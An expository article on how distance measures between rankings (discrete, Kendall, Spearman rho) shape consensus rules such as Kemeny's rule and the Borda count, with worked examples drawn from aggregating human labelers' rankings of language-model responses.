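# Distances between rankings and the value judgments they build into preference aggregation

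## Rankings, distances and consensus

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one. Voting theorists have studied it since the eighteenth century, mostly with elections in mind, and it now also arises when developers of language models ask many people which of a model's answers are best. One common method is to choose the ranking closest to all the rankings people have reported. This requires a distance, a number for how far apart two rankings are, and more than one distance is reasonable.

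The choice of distance can change the result. Suppose that seven people rank three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C. Three report BAC (B best, then A, then C), two report ABC and two report CAB. B has the most first places, but four of the seven people prefer A to B. The ranking closest to these reports has A at the top under some standard distances and B under others, because the distances count disagreement differently.

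Labelers, or annotators, compare or rank a model's outputs for its developer. Usually a labeler sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The developer then uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Some projects ask for whole rankings. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably want different answers, and ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference. OpenAI had generated three of the four to cover different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Developers often split such a ranking into pairs, so four ranked responses yield six comparisons. At other times they want one ranking for the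 whole group. In *CoVal*, a follow-up study with three responses per prompt, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) produced one by averaging the positions that labelers gave each response, which amounts to an old voting rule called the Borda count. They warn that other ways of aggregating would lead to other scores.

### Rankings and distances

A ranking is a strict order of a set of items from best to worst, with no ties and no omissions. An item's rank is its place in that order, so in BAC, B has rank 1 and A has rank 2. Three items have 6 possible rankings, four have 24, and five have 120. A profile is the collection of rankings to be combined, one per labeler, so a ranking that three labelers report appears three times. Real ballots are often incomplete, and *Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026) extends two of the main distances to ballots that list only a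 voter's top choices. Complete rankings are enough to show the value judgments that distances build into preference aggregation.

A distance d gives each pair of rankings R and S a number d(R, S). Mathematicians reserve the word, or its synonym "metric", for functions that meet four conditions, which Can and Storcken (2013) write out in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*:

- d(R, S) is never negative.
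- d(R, S) = 0 exactly when R and S are the same ranking.
- d(R, S) = d(S, R), which is symmetry.
- d(R, T) ≤ d(R, S) + d(S, T), which is the triangle inequality: a detour through S is never shorter than the direct way.

It is easy to violate the triangle inequality by accident. *A Central Limit Theorem for a New Statistic on Permutations* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2016) describes an attempt to build a distance from descents, the places where a list of numbers drops from one entry to the next. The symmetric version seemed sound until the mathematician Ron Graham produced two orderings of five items that were 6 apart, although each was only 2 from a third.

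The conditions otherwise require very little. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the simplest example, the discrete distance, which is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for any two that differ. It meets all four conditions, yet the distance is 1 whether a labeler swaps two nearly equal answers at the bottom of a list or reverses the whole list.

Most distances in use are also invariant under renaming, which means that renaming the items in the same way in both rankings does not change the distance. Can and Storcken call this neutrality. Chatterjee and Diaconis think common sense requires it, because the distance between a class's rankings on the midterm and the final should not depend on whether the teacher lists the students by last name or by identity number. Can and Storcken also construct a distance that breaks the condition. It counts the pairs of items that the two rankings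 order oppositely, and counts a pair double if it includes a chosen favored item. There can be reasons to favor an item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* mentions the presumption of innocence, under which a jury deliberately treats its two options differently, and a developer might care more about disagreements over a response that contains dangerous instructions.

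Invariance also means that a table of distances from ABC contains every distance between rankings of three items. For example, BAC and CAB must be as far apart as ABC and CBA, because swapping the names A and B turns the first pair into the second.

Symmetry and invariance together require BCDEA and EABCD to be equally far from ABCDE, although the first moves the best item to last place and the second moves the worst item to first. By symmetry, the distance from ABCDE to BCDEA equals the distance from BCDEA to ABCDE. If the items are then renamed so that BCDEA becomes ABCDE, the old ABCDE becomes EABCD, and by invariance the distance stays the same. Someone who trains a chatbot may well think the second error worse, since it puts the worst answer at the top, but no distance that meets both conditions can reflect that opinion.

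### Consensus as the least total distance

For a distance d and a profile R₁, …, Rₙ, the consensus is the ranking R that makes the total

d(R, R₁) + d(R, R₂) + … + d(R, Rₙ)

as small as possible. Its name is the median ranking, by analogy with numbers, where the median has the smallest total distance to a set of values. Several rankings can tie for it. The idea is old. Cook and Seiford adopted the median ranking as their form of consensus in *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation* in 1978, and Duchin and Tapp follow the same idea from voting theory into computer science. With the distance that counts oppositely ordered pairs, it gives Kemeny's rule.

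In the seven-labeler example, BAC differs from four of the seven reports, ABC and CAB differ from five each, and the three rankings that nobody reported differ from all seven. Under the discrete distance, BAC is therefore the consensus, with the smallest total, 4. The consensus under this distance is always the most common report, so it makes no difference that the four labelers who did not report BAC all prefer A to B.

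Halpern and colleagues write of the "normative assumptions" embedded in aggregation procedures. Here a normative assumption is a judgment about which disagreements matter, and whose. The choice of distance determines which disagreements matter, while adding up the distances gives every labeler the same weight and counts one labeler at distance 4 from the result as much as four labelers at distance 1. That second judgment is also open to dispute, since someone who thinks it worse to leave one person far from the result could square the distances before adding them, which gives a mean ranking.

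### Five test errors

Comparing one fixed ranking with simple variations of it shows which changes count as serious under a given distance. The fixed ranking can be ABCDE, which stands for any ranking of five items because renaming the items does not change the distance.

| Reported ranking | Departure from ABCDE |
|---|---|
| BACDE | The top two items have changed places |
| ABCED | The bottom two items have changed places |
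| BCDEA | The best item has fallen to last place, and the others keep their order |
| EBCDA | The first and last items have changed places |
| EDCBA | The whole order is reversed |

BACDE and ABCED each differ from ABCDE by one swap of neighbors, the first at the top of the list and the second at the bottom. If users see only the top answer, only the first swap changes what they get. *Weighted distances between preferences* (Can) observes that people may consider a disagreement over the top two more serious than one over the bottom two, or less serious.

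BCDEA is harder to judge. The labeler has moved A from first to last, which shifts B, C, D and E up one place each but leaves them in the right order among themselves. Whether those four small shifts count as errors depends on whether one cares about an item's rank or its standing relative to the other items. In EBCDA, the middle three items keep their ranks, but A and E are both on the wrong side of all three. Under some standard distances, BCDEA counts as worse than EDCBA, even though EDCBA reverses every pair and most people would expect it to be the worst possible error.

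### Fair compromise or correct ranking

How much any of these errors should count depends on what the combined ranking is for. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, finds two views of its purpose in the history of voting theory. On the view he labels relativist, people disagree because they have different preferences or values, and the aim is a fair compromise between them. On the rationalist view, held by the field's eighteenth-century founders, people disagree because they misjudge the merits of the options, and the aim is the ranking most likely to be correct. Other work, including *Objective Social Choice* (2020), uses the terms "subjective" and "objective" social choice for these two views.

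On the rationalist view, a vote is evidence. In one of Young's examples, 100 people choose between two options, a and b, and each person is right 60 percent of the time. If 55 choose a and 45 choose b, that result is about 58 times more probable if a is the better option than if b is. The calculation assumes that people judge independently and do better than chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if they do worse than chance, the probability of a correct majority decision approaches zero as the group grows.

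The two aims also have different implications for whose opinion should count for more. Young imagines a central bank committee voting on whether to raise interest rates, where two members have been right 90 percent of the time and three have been right 60 percent of the time. The rule most likely to reach the correct decision gives each of the two better judges about 5.4 times as many votes as each of the other three. Weighting by accuracy makes no sense for a compromise between people who want different things, because a preference has no track record of being right.

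Both aims occur in work on language models. Halpern and colleagues say that the usual training methods treat labelers as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth. That is plausible when the question is which of four answers gets a formula right, but much less plausible for the prompts in OpenAI's survey. OpenAI says that disagreements among its participants reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes labelers who extend the designers' own judgments, those who supply evidence, and those who have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. A developer who wants evidence about facts should choose labelers for their expertise and can take agreement among them as a good sign, while one who wants representatives needs a random or representative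 sample and has no particular reason to expect agreement.

Young shows that the two aims lead to the same method under suitable conditions, but they give distance different meanings. A large distance should mean an improbable mistake if the aim is to find the correct ranking, and a result the person would strongly object to if the aim is a fair compromise. The same two rankings can therefore need different distances. If ABCDE is correct, a labeler who misreads answer A might easily report BCDEA, so perhaps the distance should be small. But a labeler who sincerely holds BCDEA and gets ABCDE sees their least favorite answer in first place, which suggests a large distance.

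### Majorities and cycles

A much older test compares items two at a time and uses no distance. An item is a Condorcet winner if, for each other item, more than half of the labelers rank it above that item. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on voting in 1785 and held that such an item should always come first. In the seven-labeler example, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats B by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2.

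Suppose three of five labelers report ABC and two report BCA. A is again the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 3 to 2. Yet two labelers put A last and none puts B lower than second, so B has a fair claim to be the compromise. No choice of distance will make B the winner under the median ranking. Moving from ABC to another ranking S adds d(ABC, S) to the distance for each of the three labelers who reported ABC. By the triangle inequality, it reduces the distance for each of the other two by at most that amount, so the total rises. The same argument shows that any ranking reported by more than half of the labelers is the consensus under every distance, however much the minority dislikes it. In the seven-labeler example, only three labelers gave the most common report, which is why the choice of distance can matter there.

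Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If three labelers report ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each labeler's own ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as Condorcet's paradox. On the rationalist view, at least one of those majorities must be wrong, since a correct ranking cannot contain a cycle, but if the labelers want different things, nobody has made a mistake.

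A distance that is invariant under renaming cannot produce a single winner from this cycle. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A turns ABC into BCA, BCA into CAB and CAB into ABC, so the profile is unchanged. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB must therefore have equal total distances from the profile, and by the same reasoning so must ACB, BAC and CBA. Whichever trio has the smaller total, each item comes first in one of its rankings. Choosing a single winner requires some other method, such as a lottery.

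## Counting reversed pairs with Kendall's distance

The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. ABC and BCA both put B above C, but A is above B and C in the first ranking and below them in the second, so the distance is 2. Five items form 10 pairs, so two rankings of five items are at most 10 apart. The distance is named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, who wrote about it in 1938, though Can and Storcken trace its use to Gabriel Cramer in 1750.

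### Reversed pairs and adjacent swaps

The Kendall distance is also the fewest adjacent swaps (exchanges of two neighboring items) that turn one ranking into the other. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012) sketch the proof in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*. An adjacent swap changes the relative order of only the two items it exchanges, so it removes at most one disagreement, and there must be at least as many swaps as reversed pairs.

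Turning one ranking into another takes no more swaps of neighbors than there are pairs the two rankings order differently. If every two neighbors in a ranking were in the same order as in the target, the whole ranking would match the target. A ranking that differs from the target must therefore contain two neighbors in the wrong order, and swapping them removes one disagreement. Programmers call this procedure bubble sort. For example, BCDEA becomes ABCDE in four swaps, as A moves up past E, D, C and B in turn.

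| Reported ranking | Pairs reversed relative to ABCDE | Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|
| BACDE | AB | 1 |
| ABCED | DE | 1 |
| BCDEA | AB, AC, AD, AE | 4 |
| EBCDA | AB, AC, AD, AE, BE, CE, DE | 7 |
| EDCBA | all ten | 10 |

Under Kendall's distance, full reversal is the worst error. Swapping the top two answers counts as much as swapping the bottom two. A labeler who moves one answer up two places (CABDE) is as far from ABCDE as one who makes two unrelated swaps (BADCE).

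Each reversed pair also adds 1 to the distance, however far apart its items are. In BCDEA, the reversal of A and E counts the same as the reversal of A and B, although A and E are at opposite ends of ABCDE. But a distant pair cannot be reversed alone. If E is above A, each of B, C and D must be above A or below E, and either position reverses another pair, so any ranking with E above A is at least 4 from ABCDE. Large moves therefore add more to the distance than small ones, even though every pair has the same weight.

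### Kemeny's rule from pairwise votes

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed the median ranking under this distance as a form of consensus, and it is now named after him. We can find a ranking's total distance by counting, for each labeler, the pairs on which they disagree with it, or by counting, for each pair, the labelers who disagree with it. Because the second method gives the same total, Kemeny's rule needs only the pairwise votes.

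In the seven-labeler example (three BAC, two ABC, two CAB), A beats B by 4 to 3, and both beat C by 5 to 2. Three labelers disagree with the ranking ABC on A versus B, two on A versus C, and two on B versus C, for a total of 7. For BAC, the corresponding counts are four, two and two, for a total of 8. The other totals are 10 for ACB, 11 for BCA, 13 for CAB and 14 for CBA. Kemeny's rule therefore gives ABC, whereas the discrete distance gave BAC.

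The totals have a simpler form, which Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, uses as well as Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. Whatever the ranking, each pair costs at least the size of its minority. If the ranking sides with the minority, the pair costs more, and the extra amount is the majority's margin. So

total distance = sum of all minorities + sum of the margins of the majorities that the ranking contradicts.

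The sum of the minorities is the same for every ranking, so Kemeny's rule chooses a ranking that minimizes the total margin of the majorities it contradicts. In the example, the minorities add up to 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. ABC contradicts no majority, and BAC contradicts one, which has a margin of 1.

A Condorcet winner always comes first under Kemeny's rule. If it were ranked anywhere else, swapping it with the item directly above would reverse only that pair, in the majority's favor, so the total distance would fall. By the same reasoning, an item that loses to every other item comes last. If the pairwise majorities contain no cycles or ties, the Kemeny ranking agrees with all of them.

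When three labelers report ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority preferences form a cycle, so every ranking contradicts at least one of them. ABC contradicts only the majority for C over A, and its Kendall distances to the three reported rankings total 4. BCA and CAB also have totals of 4. ACB, BAC and CBA each contradict two majorities and have totals of 5, so the three reported rankings tie for the lowest total.

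A cycle with unequal majorities usually has a single ranking with the lowest total distance. Suppose four labelers report ABC, three BCA and two CAB. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. ABC contradicts only the majority for C over A, which has the smallest margin, and its total distance of 10 from the nine reports is the lowest of any ranking.

### Kemeny's axioms for the distance

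Kemeny also supported this way of measuring disagreement by setting out five axioms and showing that only one function satisfies them all. Can and Storcken state the axioms as follows.

- **Metric.** The function meets the four conditions for a distance.
- **Betweenness.** If S lies between R and T, then d(R, T) = d(R, S) + d(S, T). For strict rankings, S lies between R and T if it keeps every pair in the order on which R and T agree.
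- **Neutrality.** The distance is invariant under renaming.
- **Reducibility.** Deleting items that both rankings place identically at the top or at the bottom does not change the distance.
- **Normalization.** The smallest distance between two different rankings is 1.

BAC, for example, lies between ABC and BCA, because ABC and BCA agree only that B is above C, and BAC keeps that order. Kemeny also allowed ties, and his formula adds 2 for a reversed pair and 1 for a pair tied in only one of the rankings. This doubles every distance between strict rankings, which doesn't change the consensus.

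Dropping reducibility does not allow a distance that gives the top of a list more weight, even though reducibility seems to be the condition that makes position irrelevant. It lets one delete C, D and E when comparing ABCDE with BACDE, and A, B and C when comparing ABCDE with ABCED. Each comparison is then a swap of two items, and neutrality makes the two swaps equal. Farnoud and colleagues found, to their surprise, that for strict rankings the other four conditions still permit only the Kendall distance. They conjectured that the same holds for rankings with ties, and Can and Storcken proved it in 2013.

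The main step of the proof needs only three items. By neutrality, all swaps of the top two items have the same cost, p, and all swaps of the bottom two have the same cost, q. There are two ways to get from ABC to CBA in three swaps:

- ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA, which costs p + q + p
- ABC → ACB → CAB → CBA, which costs q + p + q

ABC and CBA disagree on every pair, so every ranking lies between them. Betweenness therefore requires the distances along each route to add up to d(ABC, CBA). Hence 2p + q = p + 2q, so p = q.

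The same argument applies to any three consecutive items in a longer ranking, so swapping the items at ranks 1 and 2 produces a ranking just as far from the original as swapping those at ranks 2 and 3, and so on down the list. By betweenness, the distance between any two rankings is then the distance for one adjacent swap times the number of reversed pairs, and normalization only sets the unit.

### The value judgment in betweenness

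The discrete distance satisfies all of Kemeny's conditions except betweenness. It puts ABC and BCA 1 apart, although BAC lies between them and the distances from ABC to BAC and from BAC to BCA add up to 2. Without betweenness, the axioms do not even imply that fully reversed rankings are farther apart than rankings that differ by a single swap.

Betweenness contains a judgment about what matters. Suppose that users see only the top answer. On the route from ABC to CBA through BAC and BCA, the top answer changes twice. On the route through ACB and CAB, it changes once. A developer might reasonably give a swap of the top two answers a weight of 2 and a swap of the bottom two a weight of 1. The routes then have total weights of 5 and 4, and the distance from ABC to CBA is the smaller total, 4. Yet the distance from ABC to BAC is 2 and the distance from BAC to CBA is 3, so going through BAC gives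 a total of 5 even though BAC lies between the other two rankings.

These weights define a valid distance, which is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and does not depend on the items' names. It breaks betweenness, as any distance must if it meets the other conditions and weights top swaps differently from bottom swaps. Someone who starts out thinking that the top matters more therefore has no reason to accept Kemeny's betweenness premise, or the conclusion of the theorem that relies on it. Farnoud and colleagues replace the premise with a weaker one, which requires only that at least one route through intermediate rankings be shortest and so allows weighted Kendall distances.

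Betweenness also affects the outcome when two people disagree. If one labeler reports ABC and the other CBA, all six rankings have a total distance of 3. More generally, as Madarasi notes, the Kemeny rankings for two labelers are exactly those that preserve the order of every pair on which they agree. A person looking for a fair compromise would probably prefer BAC, which is 1 away from one labeler's ranking and 2 away from the other's, to ABC, which matches one and is 3 away from the other. Squaring the distances before adding them would favor BAC over ABC.

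### Young and Levenglick's theorem

Kemeny's axioms are about the distance and give no reason for adding distances up. Kemeny himself left open whether the consensus should be the median or the mean ranking. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, thought this the wrong place to start, since it is the rule that makes the decision. They asked what properties a rule for combining rankings should have, and proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one with these three:

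- **Neutrality.** Renaming the items in every report renames them in the same way in the result.
- **Reinforcement**, which they call consistency. If two separate groups have at least one consensus ranking in common, the consensus rankings of the combined group are exactly those that the two groups share.
- **A Condorcet condition.** If a majority prefers A to B, no consensus ranking has B directly above A. If the vote between A and B is a tie and they are neighbors in a consensus ranking, swapping them gives another consensus ranking.

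Reinforcement is attractive in practice. If a developer's labelers in two countries separately arrive at the same ranking of four answers, it would be odd for the pooled data to give a different one. Kemeny's rule has this property because the total distance for the pooled data is the sum of the two groups' totals, so a ranking with the lowest total in each group also has the lowest total overall.

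Distance and equal votes both follow from the conditions, though the conditions mention neither. Suppose groups A and B have the same pairwise margins, and the votes of group C cancel those margins exactly. Combining C with either A or B ties every pair, so the Condorcet condition makes every ranking a consensus. By reinforcement, adding B and C to A leaves A's consensus unchanged, and adding A and C to B leaves B's consensus unchanged. Both additions produce the same combined group, so A and B must have the same consensus. The consensus can therefore depend only on the margins, and it makes no difference which labeler cast which vote.

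The three-labeler cycle shows how the conditions determine the result. Neutrality leaves three possible sets of consensus rankings: ABC, BCA and CAB; ACB, BAC and CBA; or all six. Suppose the set includes BAC, and a fourth labeler joins who also reports BAC. The consensus for that labeler alone is BAC, so reinforcement makes BAC the only consensus of the four. But the vote between A and B is now tied 2 to 2, and A and B are neighbors in BAC, so the Condorcet condition makes ABC a consensus as well. This contradiction rules out BAC, and neutrality then rules out ACB and CBA. The remaining rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, are those with a total Kendall distance of 4.

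Reinforcement in this sense applies to whole rankings, and the corresponding condition for winners is incompatible with Condorcet's principle. The conflict appears when two labelers, who report ACB and CAB, join the three-labeler cycle. The new pair's Kemeny rankings are ACB and CAB. Only CAB is also a Kemeny ranking for the cycle, and it is the Kemeny ranking for all five labelers. But A and C can each come first in both groups, so reinforcement for winners would require them to tie. Condorcet's principle instead makes C the sole winner, because C beats each of the others by 3 to 2 in the combined group. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024), five voters are enough for this conflict under any rule that treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and always elects a Condorcet winner. A developer who wants only the best answer therefore cannot rely on Young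 and Levenglick's theorem for the same guarantee when pooling groups.

The Condorcet condition is the most disputable of the three. The Borda count satisfies neutrality and reinforcement without it, and so does a variant of Kemeny's rule in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019). This rule compares rankings on larger sets of items as well as pairs, and counts a disagreement when two rankings have different favorites within a set. For the seven labelers, the set of all three answers adds 5 to the total for ABC, because five labelers do not rank A first, and 4 to the total for BAC. Both totals become 12, so A, the Condorcet winner, only ties with B. Whether that is a defect depends on how much first places should count beyond the pairwise majorities.

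Young and Levenglick also use the Condorcet condition to choose the median over the mean, Kemeny's other proposal, because only the median satisfies it. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, think this dismisses the mean too quickly.

### Position, strength of preference and ties

Farnoud and colleagues illustrate the objection about position with a list of the ten best cities to live in, which begins with Melbourne, Vienna, Vancouver, Toronto and Calgary. One altered version swaps Toronto and Calgary, and another swaps Melbourne and Vienna. Both have a Kendall's distance of 1 from the original, but most readers notice a new city in first place immediately and have to search for the other change. The difference matters in web search, where the first result gets far more clicks than the second, while results further down differ little in clicks.

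Equal counting avoids having to choose weights, which people may disagree about even if they agree that position matters. Farnoud and colleagues note that readers of a list of a hundred cities may care about the worst ten as much as the best ten. Similarly, a developer may care a good deal about last place if harmful answers belong there. Equal counting is the right choice for some purposes. For example, if a developer splits rankings into pairs and uses each pair as a separate comparison, the Kendall distance is the number of comparisons on which two labelers differ. But equal counting is hard to defend when users see only one answer, although Kemeny's rule, which relies on it, does put a Condorcet winner first when one exists.

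The Kendall distance also does not reflect how strongly people feel. In the seven-labeler example, A beats B by one vote even if the four labelers in the majority are almost indifferent and the three in the minority think A is dangerous. Reversing two nearly identical answers adds as much distance as reversing a safe answer and an unsafe one. A defender can reply that rankings contain no information about strength of preference, so no rule that uses only rankings can recover it.

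The Kendall distance counts each reversed pair once, however far apart the two answers are ranked. In the five-labeler example, the three labelers who report ABC place B directly below A, while the two who report BCA place C between B and A, which may suggest a stronger preference. The Kendall distance still counts the preference for B over A once for each of those two labelers, and ABC has a total of 4 against 5 for BAC. The size of the gap depends on which other answers are on the list. Adding a near copy of C would widen the gap between B and A in those two reports without changing how anyone feels about B or A.

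*A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* (Saari and Merlin, 2000) raises the more basic objection that the rule partly disregards the fact that each voter has a consistent ranking. The pairwise votes in the three-labeler cycle could also come from three people with inconsistent preferences, two who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and one who has all three preferences reversed. Kemeny's rule cannot tell these groups apart because it ignores which pairwise votes came from the same person. Saari (2022) attributes Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result in voting theory, to the same practice of comparing pairs independently.

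Saari and Merlin also describe a benefit of losing this information, which is that Kemeny rankings are unusually stable when candidates enter or leave. Removing the first or last item of a Kemeny ranking leaves the others in an order that is still optimal, because the votes against that item's place add the same amount to the total however the others are ordered. Removing an item from the middle can change the best order for the rest. In the nine-labeler cycle above, the Kemeny ranking is ABC, but if B is withdrawn, C beats A by 5 to 4.

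The rule can also fail to give a single answer, as it does for the three-labeler cycle. This is a fair complaint if the developer needs one ranking, but it applies to every distance that is invariant under renaming, since each produces a tie for first place in that case. Madarasi uses the classical result that if more than two thirds of the labelers agree on the order of every pair, there is no cycle and the Kemeny ranking is unique. The three-labeler cycle falls just short of this condition, with majorities of exactly two thirds. To see why the result holds, suppose there were a cycle of three items. Fewer than one third of the labelers would dissent from each of the three majorities, so at least one labeler would agree with all three. That labeler's preferences would be cyclic, which no ranking allows. Longer cycles are also ruled out, because any longer cycle among strict majorities contains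 a cycle of three.

### Computing Kemeny's rule

When there are many items, the hardest practical problem is finding the Kemeny ranking. Ten items have about 3.6 million rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

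Having few labelers does not make the problem much easier. With two, it is easy, since either labeler's ranking is a solution. In 2001 Dwork and colleagues showed that four labelers are enough to make it hard, and asked whether three are. The question stayed open until July 2026, when Peters and Madarasi independently proved that they are. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the argument that Peters published, and Peters later had it checked in the proof language Lean.

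Both proofs start from the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. In Peters's version, each point becomes six groups of items, which have two equally good orders, one for each side. Each link becomes two further items, which add less to the total distance when the ends of the link are on different sides. The best division can therefore be read from a Kemeny ranking of all these items. Finding a Kemeny ranking is also hard with five, seven or any larger odd number of labelers, because adding two labelers with opposite rankings adds one vote each way to every pair and leaves the Kemeny ranking unchanged.

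Madarasi shows that, with three labelers, checking whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking is also intractable in general. An organization that announces a Kemeny ranking of a long list may therefore have no simple way to convince outsiders that it is right.

The difficulty grows with the number of items, so it matters little for the usual labeling task, which ranks only a few. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, and a thousand labelers' reports reduce to six pairwise vote counts, so a computer can quickly try every ranking. Longer lists are often manageable too. The best order within a set of items does not depend on how the items below it are arranged, so a program can build up the answer from smaller sets. For twenty items, there are about a million sets to consider. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) describes methods that find exact answers for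 real data with up to 30 candidates.

For still longer lists, approximation methods exist, including a randomized one whose expected total distance is at most 11/7 of the minimum. But a bound on the total only weakly constrains the ranking. In the seven-labeler example, BAC's total is only one seventh above the minimum, but BAC puts a different answer first.

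## Squaring rank differences with Spearman's rho

Kendall's distance counts a reversed pair once, whether the two items are neighbors or at opposite ends of the list. Spearman's rho distance instead depends on how many places each item moves between the two rankings. The squared rank distance is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks, and the rho distance is its square root. Squaring makes one long move count for more than several short ones with the same total length. For example, ABC and BCA give A the ranks 1 and 3, B the ranks 2 and 1, and C the ranks 3 and 2. Their squared rank distance is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and their rho distance is √6, or about 2.4.

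The name comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, whose rank correlation uses the same sum of squares. Aubin, Rolland and colleagues (2026) take the square root of the sum in *Deepest voting on rankings*, while *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) calls the sum itself the "Spearman ρ distance".

### Large and small displacements

| Reported ranking | Squared differences for A, B, C, D, E | Squared rank distance | Rho distance | Kendall distance |
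|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACDE | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| ABCED | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| BCDEA | 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 4.5 | 4 |
| EBCDA | 16, 0, 0, 0, 16 | 32 | 5.7 | 7 |
| EDCBA | 16, 4, 0, 4, 16 | 40 | 6.3 | 10 |

In BCDEA, A moves four places and adds 16 to the squared rank distance of 20, while the other four items move one place each and together add only 4. Squaring also distinguishes two errors that Kendall's distance treats alike. CABDE, where C has moved up two places, has a distance of 6, and BADCE, where two pairs of neighbors have swapped, has a distance of 4. A swap at the top still counts the same as a swap at the bottom.

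Spearman's correlation rescales the squared rank distance so that it is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 on average for a random ranking. For five items it equals 1 minus one twentieth of the squared rank distance, so BCDEA has a correlation of 0 with ABCDE. Moving the best answer to last place is therefore penalized as much as the average random ordering, even though six of the ten pairs are still in the right order. Under Kendall's distance, BCDEA is 4 from ABCDE, slightly closer than the random average of 5.

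There is a simple link between the two measures. Suppose we turn some ranking into a labeler's ranking by swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order, as in bubble sort. Each swap lowers the squared rank distance by twice the gap between the two items in the labeler's ranking, where the gap is the difference between their ranks. If the labeler gives two items ranks a and b, and the swap moves them between positions p and p + 1, the squares before and after differ by exactly 2(b − a). When BCDEA becomes ABCDE, A passes E, D, C and B, which are 4, 3, 2 and 1 places from it in ABCDE, and the squared rank distance falls from 20 to 12, 6, 2 and 0. Hence

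squared rank distance = 2 × (the sum of the gaps of all reversed pairs).

Apart from the factor of 2, this is a Kendall distance that weights each reversed pair by its gap.

### The missing triangle inequality

The squared rank distance violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. ABC and BAC are 2 apart, as are BAC and BCA, but ABC and BCA are 6 apart, which is more than the total of 4 through BAC. Taking the square root fixes this, because the result, the rho distance, is the straight-line distance between two rankings when the ranks of A, B and C are treated as coordinates. ABC is then the point (1, 2, 3) and BCA is the point (3, 1, 2).

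A ranking with the smallest total squared rank distance is therefore a mean ranking under the rho distance. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) calls it a median, which is correct only if the sum of squared rank differences is accepted as a distance. The distinction changes the result in the seven-labeler example, where summing the rho distances favors BAC, with a total of about 8.5 against 9.1 for ABC, but summing their squares favors ABC.

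### Why the squares give the Borda order

To find the ranking with the smallest total of squares, write r(x) for the rank of item x in a proposed ranking, and rᵢ(x) for its rank in labeler i's report. The total is the sum of (r(x) − rᵢ(x))² over all labelers and all items. Expanding each square splits it into three sums:

sum of r(x)² + sum of rᵢ(x)² − 2 × sum of r(x)rᵢ(x).

Every ranking of m items uses the ranks 1 to m once each, so its squared ranks add up to 1² + 2² + … + m². The first two sums are therefore the same for every proposed ranking, and we can drop them. In the third, each r(x) multiplies the rank sum s(x), which is the total of the ranks that the labelers gave to x. The best ranking maximizes the sum of the products r(x)s(x).

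By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products like this is largest when the large numbers go with the large numbers and the small with the small. Suppose a ranking puts x above y although x has the larger rank sum. Swapping x and y raises the sum of products by

(r(y) − r(x)) × (s(x) − s(y)),

which is positive, since both factors are. So the best ranking lists the items by rank sum, smallest first, and items with equal rank sums can go in either order. Ordering items by rank sum is the same as ordering them by average rank, which is the Borda count. Aubin and colleagues use this exchange to show that the Borda winner comes first, and applying it to every pair of items settles the rest of the order.

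In the seven-labeler example (three BAC, two ABC, two CAB), the rank sums are 12 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C. The Borda order is therefore ABC, with a total squared rank distance of 18. BAC has a total of 20, and the other four rankings have totals from 26 to 38. Kemeny's rule also gives ABC.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* derives the average ranks differently, by allowing the consensus to be any list of numbers instead of a ranking. Calculus then shows that the list with the smallest total squared difference from the labelers' rankings is the list of average ranks. For the seven labelers, these averages are about 1.71 for A, 1.86 for B and 2.43 for C. They show that A and B are close and C is well behind, which the order ABC alone does not.

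The Borda count is also easy to compute. A program only has to add up each item's ranks and sort the sums, whereas Kemeny's rule may require searching through an enormous number of rankings.

### The Borda count as a sum of pairwise votes

The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the method in 1770. In its usual form, with m items, a labeler's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. An item gets one point from a labeler for each item that labeler ranks below it, so its Borda score is the total number of votes it receives in all its pairwise contests.

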